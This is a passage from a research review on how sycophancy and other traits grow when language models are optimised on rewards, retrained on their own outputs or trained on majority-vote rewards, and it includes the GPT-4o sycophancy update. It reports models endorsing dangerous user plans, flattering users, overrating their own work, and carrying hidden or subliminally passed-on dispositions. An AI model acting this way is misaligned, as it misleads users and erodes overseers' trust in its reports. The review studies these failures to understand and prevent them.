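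If the raters' choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the mean reward gap can be smaller than the raters' bias, but by at most $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting the choices. This assumes that all the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. The guarantee is weak for small biases. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the bias is 0.2, an average error of two percentage points makes the lower bound on the gap negative.

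Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. They also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the responses, since that person is the most likely to hold the belief.

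### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are using questions from TriviaQA (1,000 general-knowledge questions), TruthfulQA (817 questions that invite popular misconceptions) and AQuA (254 algebra problems). In some prompts, the user suggested an answer and added "but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenged the model's previous answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

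For each prompt, 64 responses were generated under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models trained on human preferences, with about 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128.

The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, so the reward favoured correction on most of them. The figure was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. If every prompt started with 60% agreement and 40% correction, and the reward were constant within each behaviour, many rounds of selection would take agreement to 100% on about a third of the prompts and to zero on the rest. Overall agreement would fall from 60% to about a third, even though the model had become completely sycophantic on some prompts. In a real network, training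 on one prompt also affects responses to others, which could make the rates on different prompts less extreme.

The 30% to 40% figure is rough. The two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different answers, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have scored the agreeing responses higher because of their encouraging tone. They did not control for length either. In one of their prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is not a fault. If the total includes these prompts, the figure overstates how often the reward favours sycophancy.

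They then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of selection. They sampled $n$ responses to each of the same prompts from a version of Llama 3 8B whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, and kept the response with the highest reward. As $n$ increased, the model's sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. This is good evidence for the theory's central claim, because they had measured the gap on responses from other models.

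A version of the same Llama model trained further by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned one. This result fits the theory less well, because the reward favoured correction on most prompts. Under the theorem, sycophancy can rise overall only if the prompts that favour agreement have larger reward gaps, or if the model is more evenly split between agreeing and correcting on those prompts.

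### From one step to many rounds

The theorem covers one optimisation step from a fixed starting model. The extension to many rounds below is not from Shapira and colleagues. It assumes that all agreeing responses earn the same reward, that all corrections earn the same lower reward, and that the KL penalty in each round refers to the latest model. In odds, the two-behaviour formula is

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{m_1}{m_0}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

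The reward multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting share, so it adds a constant to the log-odds in every round. With a reward advantage of 0.2 (the one that corresponds to raters who choose agreement 55% of the time) and a $\beta$ of 1, the log-odds after $t$ rounds are

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + 0.2\,t$$

A behaviour that starts at 55% has log-odds of 0.2 and takes about 22 rounds to reach 99%, where the log-odds are 4.6. A behaviour that starts at 5% has log-odds of −2.94 and takes about 15 rounds to reach 50%.

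| Starting share of the rewarded behaviour | After 5 rounds | After 10 | After 15 | After 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 28% | 51% | 81% |
| 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% | 98% |
| 55% | 77% | 90% | 96% | 99% |

A minority that starts at 40% overtakes the majority in the third round. Sharpening by likelihood never reverses the order of two single responses. The rarer behaviour grows slowly at first, by about one percentage point in the first round, so someone who ran only a few rounds might mistake the growth for sampling drift.

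Best-of-n can be much faster. If the outside reward always ranks agreement higher, best-of-4 raises it from 5% to 19% in one round and to 56% in two.

If the penalty always uses the original model as its reference, the growth stops after the first round, as in the earlier derivation. The 55% lean then rises to 60% and stays there.

The direction of change can also reverse between rounds when rewards vary within a behaviour. With a moving reference, ten rounds at a $\beta$ of 10 have the same effect as one round at a $\beta$ of 1. In the example with excellent corrections, agreement would therefore rise slightly to 61% over two rounds, then fall to 21% by the tenth. The average reward determines the direction in the early rounds, but the best responses gain influence as the rounds go on.

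### Where repeated selection ends

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where such a loop ends. They started from image generators such as Midjourney, which shows a user four images for each prompt and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of images that users picked this way, and later models may train on it.

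In their model of this process, the current generator produces $K$ samples, and a person picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. The next generator trains on the picks alone. A sample $x$ then has the new probability

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} e^{r(x_j)}}\right]$$

where the $x_j$ are the other samples. As $K$ grows, the expected value approaches $e^{r(x)}$ divided by its average, the same multiplier as in reinforcement learning with a $\beta$ of 1. Ferbach and colleagues conclude that $t$ rounds of selection from large sets are equivalent to one run of RLHF with a $\beta$ of $1/t$. Ordinary supervised training on selected samples therefore optimises a reward that the model never sees. With small sets, the push is weaker. If people choose between only two samples, a reward advantage of 0.2 adds about 0.1 to the log-odds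 per round, so the 55% lean takes roughly twice as long to reach 99%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ rises in every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward available. The loop stops improving only when every sample earns the same reward. In the limit, the model produces only samples with the highest reward. Everything else disappears, however common it was at the start.

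Variety survives among the samples that tie for the top score, because the loop preserves their original proportions. If a rater gives every agreeing reply the same top score, the model ends up always agreeing, but in as many different wordings as before. If the rater slightly prefers one wording, the other wordings disappear too. The proof assumes that training reproduces the selected data perfectly and that the starting model gives the top-scoring samples some probability.

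Adding data from a fixed source in every round, such as human data or samples from the original model, stops the loop from reaching this extreme but doesn't remove the bias. Let $\lambda$ be the ratio of selected data to fixed data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if $\lambda$ is below $1/(K-1)$, the KL divergence from the fixed source never exceeds $-\log(1-\lambda(K-1))$. For the 55% model with the 0.2 advantage and large sets of samples, agreement settles at about 60% if half of each round's data come from the original model, and at about 81% if only a tenth do.

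One test of the theory used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, and simulated choices based on a reward kept 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the output collapsed towards airplanes over ten rounds. When the reward was instead the classifier's confidence in its best guess, the ten classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some of them. When twice as much real data as selected data was added, the classes stayed roughly equal.

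The experiment with confidence matters for sycophancy because a developer may reward agreement without intending to. A reward for short, fluent or confident answers would also favour agreement if agreeing replies tend to be shorter, more fluent or more confident.

### When selectors disagree or make mistakes

Later work relaxes the assumption that everyone selects by the same fixed reward. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) consider a loop in which each choice follows one of two rewards, the first with probability $q$ and the second with probability $1-q$. They show that both favoured groups of responses can survive indefinitely. If each reward strongly prefers its own group, the first group's share approaches $q$, whatever its starting share. For example, a 60% majority would shrink towards 30% if only 30% of the choices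 favoured it.

With weak preferences, a smaller group can still disappear. Applying their update rule to two behaviours makes this concrete. Suppose 60% of choices favour agreement and 40% favour correction, and that each reward gives its preferred behaviour an advantage of $\Delta$. The share of agreement settles at

$$q + \frac{2q-1}{e^{\Delta}-1}$$

as long as this is below 1. For a $\Delta$ of 3, it is 61%, and for a $\Delta$ of 1, it is 72%. Once $\Delta$ falls to $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, or below, corrections die out. A population of raters with mild preferences can therefore produce a more extreme model than one with strong preferences. Averaging the two rewards into a single score would also eliminate corrections, for any $\Delta$, because the average always favours agreement.

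Falahati and colleagues' own experiment with CIFAR-10 suggests that minorities are more fragile than the ideal case implies. They measured the entropy over the ten classes in nats, where an equal split gives 2.30. Entropy was 0.03 with one preferred class, 1.10 with two equally weighted preferences, and 1.69 with five. But when one of two preferences governed only 30% of the choices, entropy was 0.04. A 30/70 split between two classes would have given 0.61, so the less common preference had almost no effect.

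Selection can also be wrong or malicious. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data (2025)* simulated people who deliberately corrupt the selection. Honest selection moved the CIFAR-10 generator towards the preferred class, and corrupted selection disrupted that shift. Adding a limited amount of real data did not prevent the disruption.

Even honest selection can have the wrong effect when models train on one another's outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyse two models that exchange training data, each with its own users. More human selection for one model can weaken or reverse its alignment with its own users' preferences, because the selection also changes the other model, whose outputs the first model then trains on. They prove that the two models reach a stable state if enough of each round's data is real.

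The 0.2 advantage in the log-odds calculation may not stay constant either. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose preferences change along with the model they use, and identifies drift in those preferences as another risk besides the loss of diversity. The advantage would grow from round to round if people who get more agreement come to expect it, and shrink if they grow tired of flattery.

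### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a deployed model that became more sycophantic after a change in its rewards. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. By OpenAI's account, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28.

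The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. It had earlier written in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (2025)* that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

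This explanation fits the covariance theorem well. Suppose the primary reward favours correction by 1 and the user ratings favour agreement by 1. If the primary reward has 70% of the weight, correction has a net advantage of 0.4. At 40% of the weight, agreement has a net advantage of 0.2, so optimisation increases sycophancy although neither reward has changed. The ratings also came from the people who wrote the prompts, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the strongest bias. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the new reward from the other changes. Those changes included fresher data and updates to how the model used memory.

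OpenAI's checks before the release mostly missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release checks tested for sycophancy. A test of whether users like the model is a poor safeguard here, because it can have the same bias as the reward.

The update supports the claim that an outside reward can make a model more sycophantic. It was not iterated self-distillation, so it is not evidence that a model's own lean grows when the model repeatedly trains on its own output. OpenAI says it trains these models first on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then by reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. The model writes the responses that are scored, but the suspected push towards agreement came from users and appeared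 within a single update.

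## Do sycophancy and other traits grow when models are retrained on their own outputs?

The four accounts disagree on three testable points: whether a trait gets stronger when a model is trained on its own text without any selection, whether a model can safely treat its own majority answer as correct, and whether rare behaviours survive many rounds of training. Experiments on sycophancy and similar traits mostly address the first point. If copying without selection is neutral, a trait should on average hold steady over repeated rounds. If models learn the way Ren and colleagues suppose, it should drift towards whatever is easiest for the original model to learn.

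### Seven implanted traits

Roe and colleagues ran the broadest test so far. The word "idempotent" in their title means that repeating an operation changes nothing. They gave models seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA's shares, and "misalignment", which in their data means reckless financial advice.

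To implant a trait, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen3 or Llama 3 model on a small set of model-written examples. That model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and everyday dilemmas, and its answers became the next round's training data. In most of the supervised runs, each round started from the original model.

They searched for the smallest number of examples that pushed the trait past 5%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on their scale. For sycophancy, those numbers were 2, 14, 16, 16 and 18. Going from 14 to 18 examples could therefore take a model from the 20% threshold past the 80% threshold.

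Each trait had 12 test questions. In one sycophancy question, the user plans to give up water and drink only beer. In another, the user has stopped taking medication because they feel fine. The threshold for amplification, a rise of 15 points out of 100, excludes slow growth as well as noise. A trait that gained two points per round would have risen only 12 points after six rounds and would count as holding steady.

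### Supervised loops mostly kept or lost the trait

Traits usually held steady or faded when models trained on their own chat answers, and the exceptions depended on small details. With 24 seed examples, the lucky trait grew in Qwen3-4B-Instruct when each round used 30 or 40 sampled answers, but with 26 it fell to almost nothing by the sixth round. More data made traits steadier but not stronger. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and with enough seed examples bliss lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing.

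Sampling drift could explain part of this pattern. Suppose a trait shows in 40% of a model's answers, and each new model copies the share in its training sample exactly. With 30 answers per round, the share would typically be 21 percentage points away from its starting value after six rounds, so many runs would pass a 15-point threshold by chance. With 1,000 answers per round, the typical deviation would be under 4 points. But drift moves a trait up as often as down, and Roe and colleagues saw much more decay than growth. They suggest that the trait weakens because each round trains a fresh copy of the original model on a few dozen answers, and the copy picks up only part of the trait in them.

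Sycophancy was one of the two traits that sometimes grew and stayed high. Before seeding, Qwen3-4B scored about 23 on it and Llama-3.3-70B about 20. In the runs where sycophancy grew, the models ended up praising every plan with the same template ("You're not just X, you're Y"). They never advised users against maxing out their credit cards or replacing surgery with essential oils.

Another version of the loop imitated how model-written text gets into web data. The models wrote free-form documents from neutral openings, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and later models trained on them. The trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism and two for misalignment. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50. Some of this growth reappeared when Roe and colleagues changed the batch size or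 the learning rate, so the 12 cases are probably not all flukes.

They then used new random seeds to repeat some of the chat runs that had shown amplification. In half of the comparison they kept the original seeded model, and in the other half they retrained it as well.

| Trait | Amplified again with the same seeded model | Amplified again with a retrained seeded model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss (falling learning rate) | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
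| Bliss (constant learning rate) | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness (reinitialised loop) | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness (continued loop) | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Sycophancy grew in only five repeats, all from one set-up that was run 10 times. Excluding hopelessness, traits grew in only 7 of 110 repeats with the same seeded model, or about 6%.

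The single success among 170 retrained models is fairly weak evidence against amplification. Roe and colleagues point out that the number of seed examples was so finely balanced that a model retrained with a new random seed often never acquired the trait, and in those cases there was nothing to amplify. For a developer whose model has a particular lean, the repeats with the same seeded model are the better guide.

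Those repeats are hard to explain if copying is neutral, because random drift should not make the same model more hopeless in two thirds of its runs. One possible cause is repetition. The runs in which hopelessness grew collapsed into loops such as "I'm sorry, I'm sorry", and retraining a model on repetitive text teaches it to repeat itself more. The judge would presumably rate an endless apology as very hopeless, so the trait score may have risen because the text became more repetitive.

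### Why continued preference training amplified traits

Traits grew reliably when Roe and colleagues switched to DPO and started each round from the previous round's weights. They tested four traits on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 40 to 160 pairs of answers per round. The lucky and bliss traits grew strongly, in some runs to an extreme, while misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly grew. They did not test sycophancy this way, although they consider it a natural candidate because users may prefer agreeable answers.

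The trait grew because the training pairs always ranked the latest model's answer above the original model's. In the terms of the covariance theorem, the trait covaried with being preferred. Roe and colleagues present this setup as a stylised version of users who always prefer the newest model.

A hypothetical calculation, not taken from the paper, illustrates why the starting weights matter. Suppose the original model shows a trait in 20% of its answers and the seeded model in 25%. Suppose a short round of DPO raises the log-odds of the trait by four times the gap between its shares in the preferred and rejected answers. The gap is 0.05, so the first round adds 0.2 to the log-odds.

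In a continued loop, the 0.2 raises the trait from the seeded model's 25% to 29%. The latest model is now further from the original, so the next push is stronger. The following four rounds raise the trait to 37%, 53%, 81% and 98%. In a reinitialised loop, the same 0.2 raises the trait from the original model's 20% to only 23%. The latest model is now closer to the original, so the next round gives 22%, and the trait fades back towards 20%.

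This matches Roe and colleagues' main finding that traits mostly failed to grow in reinitialised DPO loops. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset in each round. Harder training also produces growth in the calculation. If each round adds ten times the gap, the reinitialised loop climbs from 25% to 29%, 39% and then 61%. But in Roe and colleagues' exception, the score stopped rising after the second round, which this simple rule does not predict.

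If training reached the exact optimum of the DPO loss, reinitialising would offer even less protection. With preferred answers from the latest model $\pi_{j-1}$ and rejected ones from the original $\pi_0$, the optimum is

$$\pi_j(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left[\frac{\pi_{j-1}(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]^{1/\beta}$$

In a reinitialised loop the reference is $\pi_0$. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the trait would jump from 25% to 82% in one round. Any $\beta$ below 1 would eventually lead to runaway growth, and Roe and colleagues used values between 0.025 and 0.4. Their reinitialised loops stayed stable because each round trained only lightly, with a single pass through a small set of pairs. Their advice to limit the number of DPO rounds that build on each other is sensible, but starting afresh may not remove the risk if a developer trains much harder in each round.

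Another variant took the rejected answers from the model two rounds back instead of from the original model. Traits still grew reliably, even though early models from neighbouring rounds had almost the same trait scores. DPO can therefore learn from differences between two models' answers that barely affect a judge's scores.

Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification most likely comes from continual post-training. Their runs support a narrower claim, because keeping the weights between rounds without adding preferences made little difference. A continued loop on documents produced no amplification, and hopelessness amplified about as often in continued supervised loops as in reinitialised ones. Liu and Han also compared the two kinds of loop, using StableLM-2-1.6B and a separate random seed for each reply. After three rounds the continued loop matched the reinitialised one in variety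 of phrasing and in perplexity, and it stayed level up to the fifth, but they did not measure traits. Even so, the growth in the DPO runs seems to need both a preference that stays in the same direction and weights that accumulate its effects.

### Stronger traits, worse text and more variety

In the supervised loops, traits that grew usually damaged the text. The luckiest model ended up answering almost entirely in emojis. Continued DPO did less harm. The judge's coherence ratings mostly stayed high, but sentences were far shorter by the fourth round, and some answers turned into strings of fragments such as "Let it roll in. Let it pass."

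Roe and colleagues call this trade-off a natural shield against extreme traits. It would probably work against a trait like answering in emojis, since no developer would release a model that did so. It is much less reassuring about sycophancy, because the sycophantic models still wrote fluently while endorsing dangerous plans. Developers could easily miss a moderate rise in flattery and slightly shorter sentences when they check a model.

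The variety of the outputs is more informative about the mechanism. Roe and colleagues measured it with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it actually is. This number rose as the trait grew in the lucky DPO runs. It dropped sharply only in the three runs where the text broke down, all of which used at least 120 pairs per round and a weak penalty.

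The model became more superstitious while its wording became less predictable, whereas sharpening towards a single response would have lowered the branching factor from the start. This can happen when an outside score selects the responses, because selection can favour a whole class of responses without favouring any one wording. A developer who relied on falling entropy as a warning sign would have seen nothing wrong in the early rounds.

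### Political bias in GPT-2

An earlier experiment found that political bias grew steadily without any preference training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centre and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a synthetic version of every article by continuing its title and each 64-token block of its text. The next model was trained on these versions, and the process was repeated for ten generations. A separate classifier judged the political leaning of each article.

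Before any fine-tuning, the classifier rated 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and 47.9% as centre. Training on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to a slight majority, 53.7%. Training on the model's own text then raised it to a peak of 67.6% in the sixth generation, after which it levelled off. The centre share stayed roughly steady during this self-training, so right-leaning articles mostly replaced left-leaning ones.

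The loop favoured the model's most likely outputs, though. Wang and colleagues generated text deterministically, taking the model's best guess each time, and trained on it for five passes. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* found that truncation and repeated passes both sharpen a model, as measured by entropy, and deterministic generation goes further than any truncation.

A simulation in the paper's appendix supports the same conclusion. They drew 100,000 samples from a simple statistical distribution, fitted a new distribution to the samples, and repeated this for ten rounds. With ordinary fitting, the distribution didn't change. It narrowed around the original model's most likely value only when they gave extra weight to samples that were likely under the previous model. Weighting samples by their probability density amounts to squaring the density, so this is sharpening with an exponent of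 2.

The measurements also become hard to interpret in later generations. By the tenth, one article about immigration was largely the words "the president" repeated, yet the classifier, trained on real news, still gave it a 58% probability of being right-leaning. Earlier text is better evidence of a real shift. Where the original article said "undocumented immigrants", the model trained only on human articles already wrote "illegal immigrants". By the fourth generation the text praised Donald Trump as "a man of action", although it had already become repetitive.

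Wang and colleagues argue that bias can grow without such collapse. Mixing a random tenth of the real articles into each round kept the text readable and brought the right-leaning share down to about 42% by the tenth generation, below its starting point. But when they began with only centre articles, the centre share still rose from 72.9% to 88.2% despite the same mixing. This is their clearest case of a majority growing in readable text, but it is ambiguous because the real articles added each round were also all from the centre.

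They also looked for neurons whose weights changed along with the bias or with text quality. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 tracked the bias, 1,033 tracked quality, and 389 tracked both. They take the small overlap as a sign of separate mechanisms. This fits the overlap of about 364 neurons expected by chance if the two sets were unrelated. But these correlations can't show that either set of neurons caused the changes it tracked.

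### Feedback loops without retraining

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) raised a similar worry about self-refinement, in which a model writes an answer, criticises it, rewrites it, and keeps the new version only if it rates that version higher. The paper measured how much six models overrated their own answers over repeated rounds. For translations from Yoruba to English, a graduate student scored 50 outputs from three of the models on a 25-point scale. Over ten rounds, GPT-4's overrating rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations did not measurably improve.

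A model that keeps only the new versions it rates higher can produce this result even if rewriting has no effect on quality. Every self-rating contains some error, so the model collects the versions it overrates most. The experiment found a growing gap between the model's ratings and the actual quality of its outputs. This shows the bias that self-rating would add to the rewards in a training loop, but it does not show a trait growing through training, because no weights changed.

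*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tests sycophancy directly, comparing single replies with set-ups in which a model gets feedback and reconsiders its answer. Across six models, the added steps raised sycophancy by an average of 12.8 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. This study also didn't retrain the models, but a developer who collected training data from such workflows would begin retraining with more sycophantic text than you would expect from single-reply tests.

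### A bias that the model already had

The most important recent evidence against a purely reassuring reading comes from Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They studied models' tendency to associate certain jobs with men or women, a bias that arises without anyone implanting it. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. The model then wrote biographies at a temperature of 0.9, and they retrained it on its own outputs for five rounds without scoring or selecting the text.

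In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of each human biography, so about half of every text was still human-written. In the other, it wrote new biographies after seeing three human examples. To measure bias, Proskurina and colleagues had the model choose between two similar professions, such as nurse and physician, for each real biography. For every profession, they squared the difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women, then averaged the squares.

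| Round | Continued biographies, reinitialised loop | Continued biographies, continued loop | New biographies, reinitialised loop | New biographies, continued loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 17.4 | 15.4 | 16.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 18.2 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 20.4 | 19.7 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 17.9 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 13.5 |

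Three of the four loops ended with a clearly larger gap. For some professions, the model also shifted towards the existing stereotype, getting relatively better at recognising women as nurses and men as professors. The bias grew in both reinitialised loops, so starting afresh did not prevent amplification here.

It is less clear that the bias compounds. With continued biographies in a reinitialised loop, nearly all of the increase came in the first round. After that, the score mostly moved up and down, and it could change by four points in a single round. Because the score averages squares, random changes in individual professions also tend to raise it. Another measure, how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, fell slightly in both loops with continued biographies and rose slightly in both loops with new ones.

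Damage to a model can also hide a bias. In the last column, the gap fell back to 13.5, probably more because the model got worse than because it became fairer. Its accuracy at choosing the right profession dropped from 80% to 72% at the same time, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 42% to about 25%, which is what guessing would give.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the model visibly degrades. Part of their evidence is that perplexity kept improving, but they measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement may mean only that the synthetic biographies were becoming easier to predict.

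### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the experiments may be where the trait came from. Roe and colleagues implanted traits that the original model mostly lacked and then, in most supervised runs, restarted from that model in every round. Iterated learning predicts that such a trait will fade, because the original model has a prior against it. The gender associations and GPT-2's political slant were already in the model, so each restart brought them back. The decay of implanted traits is therefore compatible with the theory that a model's natural biases grow, and it doesn't show what would happen to a model that leans 60/40 towards agreement before any retraining.

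The studies that found amplification also used sampling and training settings that favour it. The GPT-2 loop used the model's best guesses and five training passes. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 has a much milder effect, but it accumulates. If each round copied its samples exactly, a 60/40 split between two opening tokens would become 67/33 after five rounds at that temperature. This could account for some of the growth in gender bias even if copying itself doesn't tend to strengthen a majority.

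A cleaner test would start with a natural lean of about 60% on individual prompts, sample from the model's exact probabilities, train for one pass on fresh answers, and run both kinds of loop for many rounds. Nobody appears to have published such a test for sycophancy. On current evidence, training a model on its own unselected outputs doesn't reliably strengthen a trait, and it seems unlikely to turn a slight lean into a near-certainty within a few rounds. A modest rise in the model's existing biases is still quite possible.

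Roe and colleagues' experiments cannot easily rule out a modest rise. They used only twelve questions per trait, which gives a rough score, and for the NVIDIA trait the judge actually rated general caution on questions about topics such as houseplants and road trips. Most of the loops used tens or hundreds of single-turn answers per round, far fewer than a commercial developer would use, and the models came from only two families. Roe and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that different prompts might change which runs amplify a trait.

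### Dispositions that rarely show

The misalignment trait, which might seem the most relevant to safety, rarely grew. But it consists of openly bad advice, such as putting a whole bonus into a single technology start-up. A judge can spot such advice in almost any answer, and it appears in the training data from the first round.

The results are mildly reassuring about overt misbehaviour, but they provide very little evidence about hidden dispositions, where a model behaves well in ordinary conversations and badly only in rare situations. If a model misbehaved in one answer out of a thousand, even a hundred answers to each of the 12 test questions would contain only about one example, and a training set of 30 answers would usually contain none. The trait score would hardly change whether the disposition was growing, shrinking or staying the same.

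Such a disposition may survive without visible examples in the training data. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows traits through successive models trained on data unrelated to the trait. When a trait reached the first student, it faded slowly over later generations but remained present. The study also measures how far each student's internal activations have moved from the base model's in the direction of the original teachers'. This measure could detect a trait that the model's answers no longer show. The slow fading fits the decay in most supervised loops, although the paper treats its comparison with Roe and colleagues as only qualitative.

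A model can also pass on a trait through selection, by scoring another model's answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with an undesirable disposition scores a student's answers during reinforcement learning, and the student can acquire the disposition from the scores alone. This happens only if the trait affects the scores, the scores favour answers that move the student towards the trait, and these small effects add up until they show in the student's behaviour. If a developer used each model to judge its successor's answers, checking only the training text could miss a trait passed on this way.

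## What happens when the model's own majority answer is the reward?

A majority-vote reward scores a model's answers without a separate judge. The model answers the same question several times, and the developer treats the most common final answer as correct. Every response that ends in that answer earns 1, and every other response earns 0. Developers can therefore train on questions that have no answer key. Most experiments use mathematics problems that do have one, so that researchers can check afterwards whether the majority was right.

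A majority vote counts final answers regardless of wording. In the 60/40 model, it would pool the sixty phrasings of agreement, and agreement would usually win. Selection by likelihood, by contrast, nearly eliminated the agreeing majority when its probability was split over those phrasings. Of all the self-rewards, the majority vote favours majority behaviours most directly.

### The voting arithmetic

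Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives one of them with probability $p$. That answer wins a vote among three samples if all three give it, which has probability $p^3$, or if exactly two do, which has probability $3p^2(1-p)$. Its chance of winning is therefore

$$p' = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If each round trains the model to give an answer exactly as often as it wins such votes, a 60% answer rises to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90%, 97% and 99.8% over six rounds. If the correct answer starts at 40%, it falls to 35%, 28%, 20%, 10%, 3% and 0.2%. Only an exact 50/50 split stays the same. Near 50%, each round multiplies an answer's distance from 50% by about 1.5, so an answer that starts at 51% passes 99% in the twelfth round.

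Larger votes work faster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula for $N$ independent votes,

$$\sum_{k=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

which approaches 1 as $N$ grows if $p$ is above one half. This is the usual argument for trusting a vote when each solution is more likely right than wrong. When $p$ is below one half, the chance of winning approaches zero instead. With 31 votes, a 60% answer wins 87% of the time. After a second round at that size, the other answer would have less than a one in a million chance of winning.

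An answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than any other answer. If the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and its other attempts are spread evenly over twenty different mistakes, a vote over many attempts will nearly always pick the correct answer. If a single mistake makes up 35% of attempts, the vote will usually pick that mistake. Voting therefore works well on questions where errors are scattered, and badly on those where many attempts go wrong in the same way.

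### What the theory predicts for each question

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a majority-vote reward acts like the earlier reward of 1 for agreement, so the exact solution multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* proves that repeated updates lead a model to give its initial majority answer every time. Responses that reach this answer with different wording or reasoning keep their original proportions relative to one another. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes during training and that every update makes it more common. The updates must also stay reasonably large, because otherwise the answer's share could keep rising but level off below 100%.

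*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proposition that the most likely answer's probability converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Both results treat each question separately. They imply that a model trained this way can at best become as accurate with a single answer as it was with majority voting before training.

### Early gains and then one answer for everything

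Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested the reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. At each step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each, and the majority answer to each problem served as its label. They trained separate copies on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and about 17,400 from DAPO, a harder collection. They then tested the copies on other competition problems.

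At first, training on the majority vote worked about as well as training on true labels. On all three training sets, the model's accuracy on the test problems peaked at roughly double its starting value. Training on MATH and AIME problems essentially matched the best results with true labels. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the comparison model trained on true labels kept improving. The peak was about 75% of the accuracy that the comparison model finally reached.

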